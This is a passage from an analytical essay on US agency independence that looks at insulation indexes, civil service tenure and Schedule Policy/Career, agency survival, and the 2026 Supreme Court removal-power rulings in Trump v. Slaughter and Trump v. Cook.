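The model can also count burdens on an agency as insulation. Requirements to get outside approval, consult advisory committees or have an inspector general all contribute to a higher policy score, because they tend to occur in agencies that are independent in other respects. Selin suggests that Congress uses these requirements to get information about agencies it can't easily direct. By Moe's reasoning, some were probably also concessions to opponents. An index built from features that occur together can't separate the insulation that an agency's supporters wanted from the obstacles that its opponents wanted, and the same statute often contains both.

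Different measures can also give different results for the same agency. In *Books*, a page about his own work, Lewis lists the National Transportation Safety Board, the Federal Election Commission and the National Nuclear Security Administration as examples of insulated agencies. Selin's index also rates the safety board and the election commission as insulated, but it scores the nuclear agency at −0.546 for decision makers and 0.233 for policy, nearly the same as the Department of Health and Human Services.

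### Do independent agencies feel less pressure?

To test her scores, Selin compared them with a 2007–2008 Princeton University survey of federal executives. The survey went to 7,448 people, and about a third answered. The respondents rated how much influence the White House, the Democrats in Congress and the Republicans in Congress had over policy in their agency, from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). Selin averaged the answers by agency and could match 86 agencies to her scores. In the comparison, she controlled for each agency's size, its ideology and the number of committees overseeing it.

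A one-point rise in the policy score was associated with a drop of 0.26 in perceived White House influence and somewhat smaller drops for both parties in Congress. The predicted rating of White House influence is about 3.7 for an agency built like the drug policy office and about 2.5 for one built like the Federal Reserve. The decision-maker score made no detectable difference to any of the three ratings.

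Selin's survey results don't quite support her conclusion that the traditional emphasis on boards, terms and removal protection may be misplaced. When she replaced her scores with a simple yes or no for independent commissions, commissions reported 0.43 less White House influence. That model explained 42 percent of the variation between agencies, compared with 48 percent for the model using her scores. It did nearly as well mainly because commissions also tend to have high policy scores. Her decision-maker score predicted nothing, but that is weak evidence that removal protection doesn't matter, because the score ranks the CIA above the Federal Reserve and may itself be flawed.

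The dates also differ, since the statutes are as they stood in 2013 and the executives answered five years earlier. Little will have changed for most agencies in between, but financial regulation went through a major reform.

#### Perceived influence

Selin offers her own reason why the decision-maker score might not match the influence executives report in the survey. A president who can pick an agency's leaders freely will pick people who already share his goals. Nobody in the agency then sees him intervene, so its executives may report little White House influence in the agencies where he has the most.

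Her results offer weak evidence that this happens. Under President Bush, a Republican, executives in more conservative agencies reported less White House influence than those in liberal ones. Bush probably had at least as much say over agencies that agreed with him but less need to push them, and executives notice pushing. Weingast and Moran had raised the same problem about congressional hearings.

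One way around the limits of surveys is to look at what agencies do. Berry and Gersen's *Agency Design and Political Control* uses the distribution of federal money, which many agencies hand out and which researchers can trace. It finds that an agency's responsiveness to politicians varies with the share of its top jobs held by political appointees. This suggests that who runs an agency matters, whatever executives say in surveys. Spending is a limited measure, though, because a safety regulator can be very responsive to the White House without distributing any money.

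#### Statutes and practice

An index of statutes can also be wrong because agency practice doesn't always match the statutes, or because the index leaves some provisions out. The Federal Communications Commission kept staggered terms after they had dropped out of its current statute. Hundreds of provisions that let Congress or its committees veto an agency's action are still in the law, although the Supreme Court ruled against such vetoes in 1983. Agencies generally comply with them to avoid a quarrel. The Securities and Exchange Commission scores 3.422 on policy, yet after the 2008 financial crisis its policy followed the president's preferences. The Postal Service appears in 32 titles of the U.S. Code, but Selin coded only the main one.

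In Europe, formal independence may even attract political interference. *The politicization of regulatory agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik 2016) found that the more legally independent a regulator was, the more likely its top posts were to go to people with ties to a governing party. A party has more reason to choose an agency's leaders carefully if it can't instruct the agency later. On this evidence, an independent regulator might be responsive to the government that appointed its leaders but not to the next one, which is roughly what Moe's winning groups want.

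*What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2015) presents the published version of the index, which keeps the 50 features and the 321 agencies. Such scores describe the law at one date, and the government can change how it treats a law without changing the text. According to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium, the Justice Department told senators in February 2025 that it would no longer defend removal protection for members of certain commissions. That announcement would not have changed those commissions' scores.

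Researchers still don't agree on what they are trying to measure. In a working paper, Caughey and his coauthors (2024) propose that an autonomous agency must form its own goals and be able to act on them effectively, which takes staff, money and some cohesion. Legal insulation is at most part of that. This would help explain why the railroad commission Carpenter studied took orders from Congress despite its formal independence.

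## Civil service tenure as protection for a departing government's staff and policies

The features in these indexes mostly concern the few people who lead an agency. About two million people work under such leaders in the US government, and nearly all have had tenure, meaning the government can dismiss them only for stated reasons, such as misconduct or poor work, and only by a set procedure.

Tenure helps a government that expects to lose office by keeping the staff it hired in their posts. The next government cannot give those jobs to its own supporters, and the staff who remain may still favor the old government's policies, so tenure can limit coalitional drift.

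### Why a party would give up jobs for its supporters

Suppose the right to fill an agency's posts is worth 10 to whichever party holds office in a given term, and each party counts its rival's gain as its own loss. A party that will win the next election with probability q can expect 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, from the posts next term. If it fills the posts now and passes a tenure law, neither party gains anything from them next term, so the law is worth passing if q is below one half.

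The second effect makes tenure attractive to some parties that are slight favorites. If a party values the delay its remaining staff would cause a rival government at 4, tenure brings it a further 4(1 − q), and the threshold rises to about 0.58. But a party that has just returned to office after years away has the opposite incentive, because tenure would protect the other side's people, who hold the posts.

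Murray Horn gave a different reason for tenure in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995). Interest groups support legislators in exchange for laws, and they value a law more if they expect it to last. Legislators cannot bind their successors, but they can leave the law's administration to officials with steady views whom the next government cannot easily replace. In Horn's account, tenure therefore makes legislation credible. The officials need not belong to any party, and the legislators benefit immediately, even if they never lose an election.

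*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2004) describes Horn's idea as a form of policy insulation like Moe's. It objects that the idea cannot explain why some places adopted such rules long before others, since legislatures everywhere have trouble binding their successors. The party explanation accounts for these differences better because the risk of losing office varies.

A third explanation, from Gailmard and Patty, is that tenure builds expertise. Learning how an agency's programs and accounts work takes effort, and the knowledge is worth much less in any other job. Suppose an official puts the burden of learning the work at 5 and the value of the policy influence it brings at 3 a term. She won't learn it for one term. Two certain terms would bring her 6, but if she has only an even chance of keeping her job for the second, she can expect 4.5 and still won't learn it. She needs at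 least a two-thirds chance of staying.

In their model, tenure motivates officials to learn the work only if they care about policy and the legislature lets the experts among them move policy somewhat toward their own views. Officials who care only about pay tend to leave, because private employers pay at least as well. Tenure therefore gradually fills the government with knowledgeable officials who have their own policy views. This can happen without any party intending it, but a new government may find these officials as frustrating as its predecessor's loyalists.

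### The Pendleton Act

The Pendleton Act of 1883, which began the US federal merit system, is the classic case of a departing party protecting its people. Until then, presidents gave government jobs to supporters, often on the advice of members of Congress and local party bosses. Support for reform grew after a disappointed job-seeker fatally shot President Garfield in 1881, but Congress did not act until after the Republicans lost the House by a wide margin in November 1882. The outgoing Congress then passed the bill within weeks, and President Arthur signed it in January 1883.

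Republicans had filled most federal posts for two decades and had reason to fear losing the 1884 presidential election, which they did lose. All five senators who voted against the bill were Democrats. One opponent, Joseph Brown of Georgia, proposed renaming it a bill to keep in office the Republicans who controlled the patronage.

But the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that voters had just punished a party that seemed indifferent to reform. The bill's sponsor, George Pendleton of Ohio, was a Democrat, and many other Democrats voted for it. The Act also barred officials from dismissing covered staff for refusing to do political work, so Republicans gave up that threat before the 1884 campaign, when they could have used it.

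The Act's narrow coverage is even harder to reconcile with a plan to entrench Republicans. It required examinations for only about a tenth of federal posts, mainly clerkships in Washington and jobs in customs houses and post offices with at least fifty employees. When Democrats took office in 1885, they could still hand out the rest, including tens of thousands of small-town postmasterships.

The Pendleton Act did not provide tenure either. *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the rule with which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has now reduced job protection, emphasizes this. Staff covered by the Act could not appeal a dismissal, and their superiors needed no cause to dismiss them. According to OPM, the reformers thought such protection unnecessary, because an official who could not give a job to a friend had little reason to dismiss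 the person holding it. If that is right, the Act could stop the next government from giving jobs to its supporters but did little to stop it from dismissing staff who disagreed with its policies.

Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap have another explanation. As Gailmard and Patty summarize it, politicians welcomed merit rules because the bureaucracy had grown too large for them to check whether their appointees were doing the political work expected of them. The federal workforce grew from 51,000 in 1871 to 100,000 in 1881. The Act's focus on large offices fits this explanation well, since a local politician could judge a village postmaster more easily than a clerk in the New York customs house.

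#### Extensions by departing presidents

The Act allowed presidents to add posts by order, and the staff already holding those posts usually kept them without taking the examination. An extension could therefore protect a president's appointees directly. Several came at suggestive moments:

| President and date | Posts added | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland, January 1889 | Railway mail clerks | Harrison, a Republican, delayed the change and replaced many clerks first |
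| Harrison, January 1893 | Staff of post offices with free delivery | Cleveland returned to office two months later |
| Cleveland, May 1896 | About 30,000 posts | McKinley, a Republican, took several thousand back out in 1899 |
| Roosevelt, November 1908 | About 15,000 small-town postmasters | Taft, Roosevelt's chosen successor, took office |
| Taft, October 1912 | About 36,000 more postmasters | Wilson, a Democrat, made them compete for their posts in 1913 |

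Cleveland in 1889 and Harrison had already lost reelection when they extended the civil service system, and Taft was about to lose. Roosevelt's order doesn't fit the pattern, because his successor was a friend. It suggests that presidents near the end of their terms sometimes extended the system because they believed in it, or because they no longer needed the jobs themselves. The protection was also weak, since Harrison, McKinley and Wilson each got around an order that his predecessor had issued without Congress.

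Real tenure came later and for other reasons. A 1912 law required agencies to have cause for a dismissal and to give written notice of the reasons, but it allowed no appeal outside the agency. Congress gave veterans an outside appeal in 1944, apparently fearing that agencies would hire them as the law required and then find excuses to dismiss them. OPM dates full outside review for other staff to the 1970s. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 put most of these rights into one system, with appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

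Presidents also removed posts from civil service protection. In 1953 Eisenhower, the first Republican president in twenty years, created Schedule C, a category of confidential and policy posts that each new government can fill and empty as it likes. We would expect this of a party returning to power with a workforce that its opponents had hired.

### When other governments adopted merit systems

New York adopted a merit system in 1883 and Massachusetts in 1884, but no other state followed until 1905. Researchers can use these differences in timing to test explanations for reform. Ruhil and Camões (2003), in *What Lies Beneath*, traced state adoption to political forces, including party competition. Ting, Snyder, Hirano and Folke (2013), in *Elections and Reform*, modeled a governing party that can keep patronage or abolish it for both parties. They predicted that the governing party would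 choose reform as its electoral strength declined, and reported that the states' adoption dates supported this.

Federal hiring requirements make the state evidence harder to interpret. From 1939, Congress required states to hire by merit in programs that it funded under the Social Security Act. A state that adopted a general merit system soon afterwards may have been extending rules it already had to follow, regardless of its governing party's electoral prospects.

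Lapuente and Nistotskaya (2009) argued in *To the Short-Sighted Victor Belong the Spoils* that politicians who expect to lose office soon will choose patronage, because it benefits them immediately while a competent bureaucracy takes years to show results. Politicians who expect to stay will invest in a merit system. In their account, a high risk of losing office therefore delays reform, whereas Ting and colleagues expect it to bring reform forward.

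Both could be right about different governments. A party that has held office for decades has already filled the posts, so it gives up little by passing a tenure law once its prospects fade. A weak coalition that took office last year and may fall next year hasn't filled them, so a tenure law would protect its predecessors' appointees. In that case, measures of how close the last election was, or how often governments change, leave out the most important factor, which is who hired the current staff.

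A close contest can also matter because it balances what the parties would lose from reform. In *Politician's Dilemma* (1994), a study of Latin America, Barbara Geddes argued that legislators pass reform when the main parties control similar amounts of patronage, because each then gives up about as much as its rivals. This gives both sides a reason to agree even if neither expects defeat.

Christian Schuster's work on countries where patronage is still common challenges the idea that a close election encourages a government to grant tenure. Staff who will lose their jobs if their party loses have a strong reason to campaign for it, so a party that grants tenure before the vote gives up some of their help when it most needs it. The best time to grant tenure is after a defeat but before the handover, as Harrison did in 1893, but a government may be unable to get a law through the legislature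 in those few weeks.

Schuster also compared Paraguay and the Dominican Republic and argued that it matters who controls government jobs. If legislators hand them out and the president cannot, the president may support merit hiring to take that power away from them. Reform then results from a current conflict between branches and has little to do with the next election.

### Appointees who become career staff

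A departing government can also protect individual political appointees by moving them into tenured posts. Americans call this burrowing in. An appointee who would have to leave on inauguration day competes for a permanent job, perhaps in the same office, and stays on under the next president.

Federal agencies reported 144 such moves to GAO between May 2001 and April 2005, and 139 between May 2005 and May 2009, or about 35 a year in a government with some 4,000 political appointees. GAO found that 117 of the 139 had followed the proper procedures. Since 2010, OPM has reviewed such moves in advance throughout a president's term.

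The agencies' reports may have missed some cases, and one former appointee who runs a policy office can have more influence than many clerks. But very little of any influence a departing president has over the career service today can come from political appointees moving into career jobs ("burrowing"), because most career staff joined through ordinary hiring under presidents of both parties.

### Schedule F and Schedule Policy/Career

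In October 2020, two weeks before the election he lost, President Trump signed an order to reduce tenure by creating Schedule F, a new category for career staff who influence policy. The 1978 Act had excluded posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from its rules on dismissal, but earlier presidents had applied that exclusion only to political appointees, mostly under Schedule C. Trump's order applied it to career officials, such as people who write regulations, and so removed their right to appeal dismissal.

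No agency had moved anyone into Schedule F by the time Trump left office. President Biden abolished it in January 2021, arguing that it offered "a pathway to burrow political appointees into the civil service", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. The 2020 order did relax competitive hiring for Schedule F posts, so Trump could have filled them with his own people. But those people would have had no tenure, so Biden could have easily dismissed them.

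In December 2022 the National Treasury Employees Union asked OPM for regulations that would stop a later president from bringing Schedule F back. OPM issued them in April 2024, seven months before the election. They had three parts:

- The exclusion for policy-influencing posts applied only to political appointees.
- Agencies had to follow set procedures when moving posts between categories, and employees could appeal some of these moves.
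- Employees who had tenure kept it, even if an agency moved them into an excluded post against their will.

OPM (2024) presented the rule as protection for nonpartisan staff. The rule also closely fits Moe's theory, because a government in danger of losing office acted at the request of an organized group and used procedure to protect its officials from its opponent. OPM admitted at the time that it could not prevent a president from creating new categories or moving employees into them.

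Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revived the order on his first day, renaming the category Schedule Policy/Career. He could suspend the first two parts of the 2024 rule immediately, because OPM had based them on powers that presidents had delegated to it. OPM had based the third part on its own statutory authority, so it had to go through rulemaking to remove it. It proposed the change in April 2025 and received 40,500 comments, about 94 percent opposed and 5 percent in favor. The final rule came out in February 2026. The 2024 rule helped delay the reversal by more than a year but did not stop it.

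The new rule keeps competitive hiring, which the 2020 order would have relaxed. The president chooses which posts go into the new category, a decision the earlier order left to OPM. Employees in those posts can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the law's list of prohibited practices, including retaliation against whistleblowers, no longer covers them. Agencies must ban the same practices in their own policies, but OPM acknowledged when it announced the rule that the agencies, rather than the independent Office of Special Counsel, will enforce those bans.

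#### Who lost protection in June 2026

OPM estimated that about 50,000 posts, roughly one in forty federal jobs, would move into the new category. Executive Order 14410, which Trump signed on June 3, 2026, moved about 8,000. That still roughly tripled the number of federal employees whom the president's officials can dismiss at will, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). Agencies had seven days to tell the people affected.

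Officials said that 97 percent of the posts were at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, or above. They did not make the details easy to find, and in July more than 50 Democratic lawmakers demanded better records (Wagner 2026, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*). The best account is *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), for which the law professor Nicholas Bednar built a dataset from the order's 229-page appendix. He counted over 4,800 positions in 54 agencies, several of which may have more than one employee in the same position.

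Coverage is very uneven. The White House budget office listed 137 positions in a staff of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed 81 in a workforce of over 74,000. Many of the posts deal with hiring, budgets and purchasing, and control over an agency's hiring and budget managers gives a president a good deal of control over its daily work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed epidemiologists and physicians, but Bednar could not tell from the appendix what policy they make.

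A senior official told reporters that the president was focusing on the most senior staff and did not plan to add more posts. Bednar suspects that the administration is starting with the clearest cases for legal reasons and plans to add weaker ones after a favorable ruling. The evidence so far fits both explanations.

### Neutral protection or entrenchment

The Trump administration's OPM wrote that the existing limits on removal "entrench bureaucratic policy-resistance" and frustrate a president whom voters elected to carry out a program. OPM director Scott Kupor told reporters that officials may hold any political views but must carry out lawful directives. Trump's orders likewise say that employees need not support the president, but that failing to implement his policies faithfully is grounds for dismissal.

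OPM's evidence is mostly about poor work. In surveys it cites, 41 percent of federal supervisors were confident that they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and 26 percent that they could do so for poor performance. The Department of Health and Human Services, with about 90,000 employees, reported dismissing 5, 4 and 7 tenured career staff for poor performance in three successive years. Those numbers are very low, even allowing for people who resign before they are dismissed. They support making dismissal easier for everybody, but they are little evidence of whether senior officials obstruct presidents. For that, OPM relies on particular cases and on press reports of resistance during Trump's first term.

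The unions see tenure as neutral protection for competent officials under any president, and its removal as partisan. Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees, said that the order strips officials of due process "so they can be fired for political reasons", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Strips Protections From 8,000 Federal Workers*. He also predicted that employees would stop reporting waste and fraud, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*. Democracy Forward, a legal group that is suing the administration, argues that the public also loses when the government can fire experts without cause.

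In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials who can lose their jobs at any time have less reason to become experts, as the unions claim. But tenured experts in the model also pull policy toward their own views, as the administration complains.

Data on federal employees also give some support to each side. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched personnel records to voter registrations and found that about half of career staff were Democrats and a much smaller share were Republicans. They also found that contracts overran their budgets by about 8 percent more when the official in charge did not share the president's party. So a Republican president does face a workforce that leans Democratic, at some cost. But the balance between the parties hardly changed when the presidency did, so departing governments were not filling the career service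 with their own people. The problem the administration describes is closer to bureaucratic drift than to entrenchment by its predecessor.

The unions are not entirely neutral either. Their members benefit from tenure, and one union asked for the 2024 rule to block one candidate's known plan. Unions can want to protect their members and also believe that tenure is good for the country, just as the employers who wanted a separate appeals commission for OSHA could act in their own interest and still believe the commission was good policy.

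The administration's neutrality is more open to question in hiring. The new rule forbids loyalty tests, but after an order that Trump signed early in his second term, federal job applications began asking candidates how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. More than 70,000 job postings included the question, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*. On September 11, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the government to stop asking it while the unions' case continues, but he did not bar agencies from using answers they already had. If presidents could select career staff this way, their successors would have a much better reason to call tenure a form of entrenchment.

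### The lawsuits

Several groups have sued over Schedule Policy/Career, including the National Treasury Employees Union in Washington and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, with four unions, in Maryland. Most of the cases were on hold until the president named the posts. In March 2026 the Washington court agreed that the Treasury union could file a new complaint within 14 days after he did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). The June order naming the posts therefore allowed the litigation to resume.

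One dispute is over what "policy-making" and similar terms in the law mean. The unions say Congress meant political appointees, while the administration applies the terms to career officials who influence policy. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but it is unsettled whether they must defer to a president's reading in an executive order.

Another dispute is over how closely courts may examine the decision. Federal law lets the president exempt posts from competitive hiring when "conditions of good administration" make this necessary. A federal appeals court once struck down an OPM exemption because OPM had not properly justified it. But courts have held that the president is not an agency and so is not covered by the Administrative Procedure Act. The administration may have avoided the kind of review OPM faced by having Trump choose the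 posts himself.

The employees can also argue that tenure is a form of property, which the Constitution bars the government from taking away without notice and a hearing. Bednar considers this a serious claim but expects the Supreme Court to be less receptive to it than the lower courts.

Two related cases concern "Article II" firings, in which the administration cites the president's constitutional powers to dismiss career employees without following the civil service laws. In June the full federal appeals court that hears most civil service cases agreed to take up one of them, a rare step (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October Judge Jesse Furman in New York ruled against the administration in the other, writing that its argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

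Congress could restore tenure for senior officials if the courts ultimately accept only the administration's reading of the 1978 Act, but a new statute might not be enough if they accept its constitutional argument. A bill before the current Congress, the Saving the Civil Service Act, would limit a president's power to move career posts out of the protected categories. Until Congress acts, the next president can cancel Trump's order as quickly as Biden canceled the first one, or keep it and use it to dismiss the same 8,000 officials.

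## How long insulation lasts: agency terminations and the courts to 2026

Presidents created, abolished and revived Schedule F by order in under five years. Moe's theory depends on longer-lasting protections, because a group that makes its agency less effective in order to protect it has done so for nothing if the protection doesn't last.

### How long agencies survive

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the bureaus inside executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only about 15 percent of the 1923 group had disappeared. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, pointed out that this method favors survivors, because an agency that began in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither year.

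Lewis used the federal government's official manual to list 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 of them (59 percent) had ended. He counted an agency as ended if a reorganization replaced it, so the 250 include four narcotics agencies that the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced, although supporters of strict drug enforcement were better off afterwards. The government nearly always passed a closed agency's work to another body, so the 59 percent measures how often an agency's design ends, which is what matters for Moe's theory.

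Lewis also saw a gap in the theory. Groups insulate agencies because they fear losing elections, but a new majority could repeal the insulation too. He argued that insulation lasts partly because laws are hard to pass and partly because Congress has little wish to close an agency that does roughly what its middle members want. Those members' views change slowly, while the presidency can switch parties in one election, so an agency beyond the president's reach should stay closer to Congress. Lewis had no measure of what agencies did, so he could test only whether insulated agencies last longer.

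His main model is

ln T = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error,

where T is an agency's lifetime and each x is 1 if the agency has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. A feature with coefficient b therefore multiplies the typical lifetime by eᵇ. The multipliers in this table follow from Lewis's coefficients, and the survival chances are his own estimates:

| Feature | Multiplies typical lifetime by | Chance of surviving fifty years |
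|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 | 20 to 30 points higher |
| Outside presidents' reorganization plans | 11.6 | Much higher |
| Outside normal White House budget review | 4.1 | Nearly 60 percent, against 20 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 | 35 percent, against 25 |
| Required balance between parties | 3.2 | More than twice as high |
| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 | About a third as high |

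A commission with no other protection does not last as long as an ordinary bureau. If its members also have fixed terms and must come from both parties, the multipliers combine to about 2.5, so it should last much longer than a bureau.

Some of these estimates are shaky. The very large figure for agencies outside reorganization plans rests on a single closure, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Lewis probably overstates the effect of escaping budget review, because he included agencies that gained the exemption after their founding, and they had to survive long enough to gain it. The estimate for fixed terms is consistent with agencies lasting anywhere from a fifth less time to nearly three times as long. The fifty-year figures are mostly projections, since only agencies created in 1946 and 1947 could have reached that age by 1997.

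Another model let political conditions change from year to year. An agency's risk of closure rose by 65 percent when the presidency passed to a different party from the one that held it at the agency's founding. The risk was about 60 percent higher when one party controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. A change of party in the House had a smaller and uncertain effect. Carpenter and Lewis found that tight budgets made closures less likely, so money seems to matter less than one might expect.

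Lewis concluded that presidents face a growing number of agencies they can't direct. As a senator in 1938, Harry Truman wanted the independent Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate waterways so that transportation would be "no political football", but as president he complained that transport policy was fragmented and supported a single department.

Lewis counted fixed terms but not removal protection. Agencies lost that protection but survived. Congress did not repeal it, so presidents who wanted it gone had to persuade judges.

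### Removal protection from 1935 to 2020

The Supreme Court ended this protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), and the majority recounted how it had begun. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that President Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent and described the president's power to dismiss executive officers in sweeping terms. In 1933, President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a Republican on the FTC, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for his back pay.

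In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC held no part of the executive power because its work, filling in the details of laws and judging complaints, was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Humphrey was a former congressman with links to the lumber industry who thought the commission had been spreading socialist propaganda, hardly the neutral expert that this reasoning suggests. Removal protection had served the purpose that Moe's theory gives to insulation, helping the last government's appointee outlast a hostile president.

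Within weeks of the ruling, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to include removal protection, citing the decision as the reason. Senators reconsidering the Federal Reserve's removal protection waited until the Court had ruled, then kept the protection.

The Court applied the 1935 ruling to protect just one more commission, in 1958. In 1988 it upheld removal protection for a special prosecutor but conceded that the FTC had probably always held executive power. In 2010 it began to strike protections down.

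*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned an agency with one director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. The Court refused to extend the 1935 ruling, which it said covered commissions, to an agency with a single head. It struck down the limit on dismissal but left the bureau and its powers in place. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for himself and two others, suggested that Congress could restore some independence by turning the bureau into a commission, but in 2026 he wrote the opinion that closed off that option.

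### Dismissals before the ruling

In 2025 President Trump dismissed dozens of officials who had removal protection. His letters to the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, gave no cause that the statute allowed and said that keeping them on was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

Members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Lower courts at first reinstated several of them because the 1935 ruling was still the law. The Supreme Court then suspended those decisions. In the case of Gwynne Wilcox of the NLRB, it said the government would probably show that the board exercises considerable executive power. The Court relied on the Wilcox order in *Trump v. Boyle* in July 2025, when it let Trump remove three members of the Consumer Product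 Safety Commission.

On September 22 the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) order also allowed Trump's firing of an FTC commissioner and scheduled full argument. The Court declined early appeals from Wilcox and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board. ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* interpreted this as a sign that the justices intended to use Slaughter's case to settle the removal question for more than 50 agencies and government corporations.

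These orders were provisional, but they gave the president most of what he wanted, because a commissioner who eventually won her case would still have missed a year or more of decisions. In December a federal appeals court went further and held that the president could dismiss members of both the NLRB and the Merit Systems Protection Board even under the 1935 ruling.

### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

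On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the FTC's removal protection is unconstitutional, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts began from the clause that vests "the executive Power" in one president. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and that voters can hold the president responsible for those subordinates' actions only if he can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. Roberts treated all of this as executive work and therefore counted the commissioners among the president's subordinates.

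The justices disagreed most sharply about 1789, when the First Congress set up the earliest departments. The House deleted a clause that gave the president power to dismiss the Secretary of Foreign Affairs, because supporters of the deletion thought he already had that power and didn't want to seem to be granting it. The majority took this to show that the power comes from the Constitution and that Congress can't limit it. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the House had debated only whether the president had this power at all, not whether a later statute could restrict it.

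She argued mainly that the Constitution leaves this choice to Congress and the president. Its text does not mention removal except by impeachment. Congress had given commissioners removal protection since 1887, more than a dozen presidents had accepted it, and the Court had approved it for ninety years. Congress had also given these agencies large powers on the understanding that presidents would not fully control them, so she called the ruling a "bait and switch".

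The majority answered that agencies insulated from the president are still subject to politics because they become more responsive to Congress. It quoted a 2001 article in which Kagan, then a law professor, wrote that such insulation tends to increase Congress's authority over an agency. Lewis's theory of why agencies last rests on the same idea, and Carpenter's history of the Interstate Commerce Commission supports it, though neither is enough to show that it holds for every commission.

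Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of the dissenters' worry. Before the ruling, a business that had offended the White House might have had to fear one regulator, but now a president could turn several on it at once. Congress could take back the powers it had delegated, but a president would probably veto the bill. Congress would then need two thirds of each house to recover powers it had given away by a simple majority. Gorsuch called this a ratchet and wanted the courts to limit the delegations.

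### The Federal Reserve exception

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the first such attempt in the central bank's history. An administration official had accused her of lying on mortgage documents before she joined the bank, which she denied. A district court blocked her removal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift that order while the case continued.

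On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court refused by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* to extend that ruling to the Federal Reserve. Roberts again wrote the opinion. According to law firm DLA Piper's summary of both cases, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the Court said the Federal Reserve belongs to a tradition of central banks outside direct presidential control and does not exercise executive power in the way the FTC does. A president therefore still needs cause to remove a governor, and can't use "cause" as a cover for getting a more agreeable one. Cook was also entitled to notice and a chance to respond before any dismissal.

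The Congressional Research Service describes *Cook* as upholding the governors' protection, which is a little strong for a ruling on a request for a stay. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, called the ruling narrow. The president may try again to fire Cook with proper notice, and the lower courts still have to decide whether the alleged fraud would be sufficient cause.

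The distinction between the Federal Reserve and the FTC is also hard to defend on the majority's own terms, because the Fed writes and enforces binding rules for banks much as the FTC does for other businesses. The dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the constitutional rule. The majority points to history, but economic risk probably mattered too. Justice Kavanaugh warned in *Cook* that doubt about the Fed's independence could destabilize the economy.

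### What the rulings reach and what they leave

*Slaughter* decided only the FTC's case, but its reasoning covers most commissions. The day after the ruling, the justices turned down an appeal by a former member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which left the appeals court's decision against the board in place. DLA Piper expects lower courts to work through the remaining agencies one at a time. The other devices that insulate agencies are in a mixed state:

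| Device | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Removal protection for commissioners | Gone at the FTC and probably at any commission that makes rules, judges cases or sues; still in force at the Federal Reserve |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Still law, but a president can end a term early |
| Limits on members from one party | Still law, but a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty |
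| Freedom from White House review of rules | A 2025 order ended it for many commissions |
| Funding outside yearly appropriations | Unchanged |
| Power to sue without the Justice Department | Unchanged, but the officials who use it answer to the president |
| Tenure for career staff | Undecided |
| Required procedures and court review | Unchanged |

Fixed terms and party limits have already weakened at the FTC. Its statute provides for five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, but by the time of the ruling it had two, both Republicans. The features Lewis found to be the most reliable predictors of an agency's survival, such as party balance, are now much weaker signs of its independence.

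The ruling also makes some ways of insulating an agency work against each other. An agency scores as more independent on Selin's index if it can go to court on its own and has its own judges, but powers of this kind persuaded the Court that the FTC is executive. Having more of these powers therefore weakens an agency's claim to removal protection.

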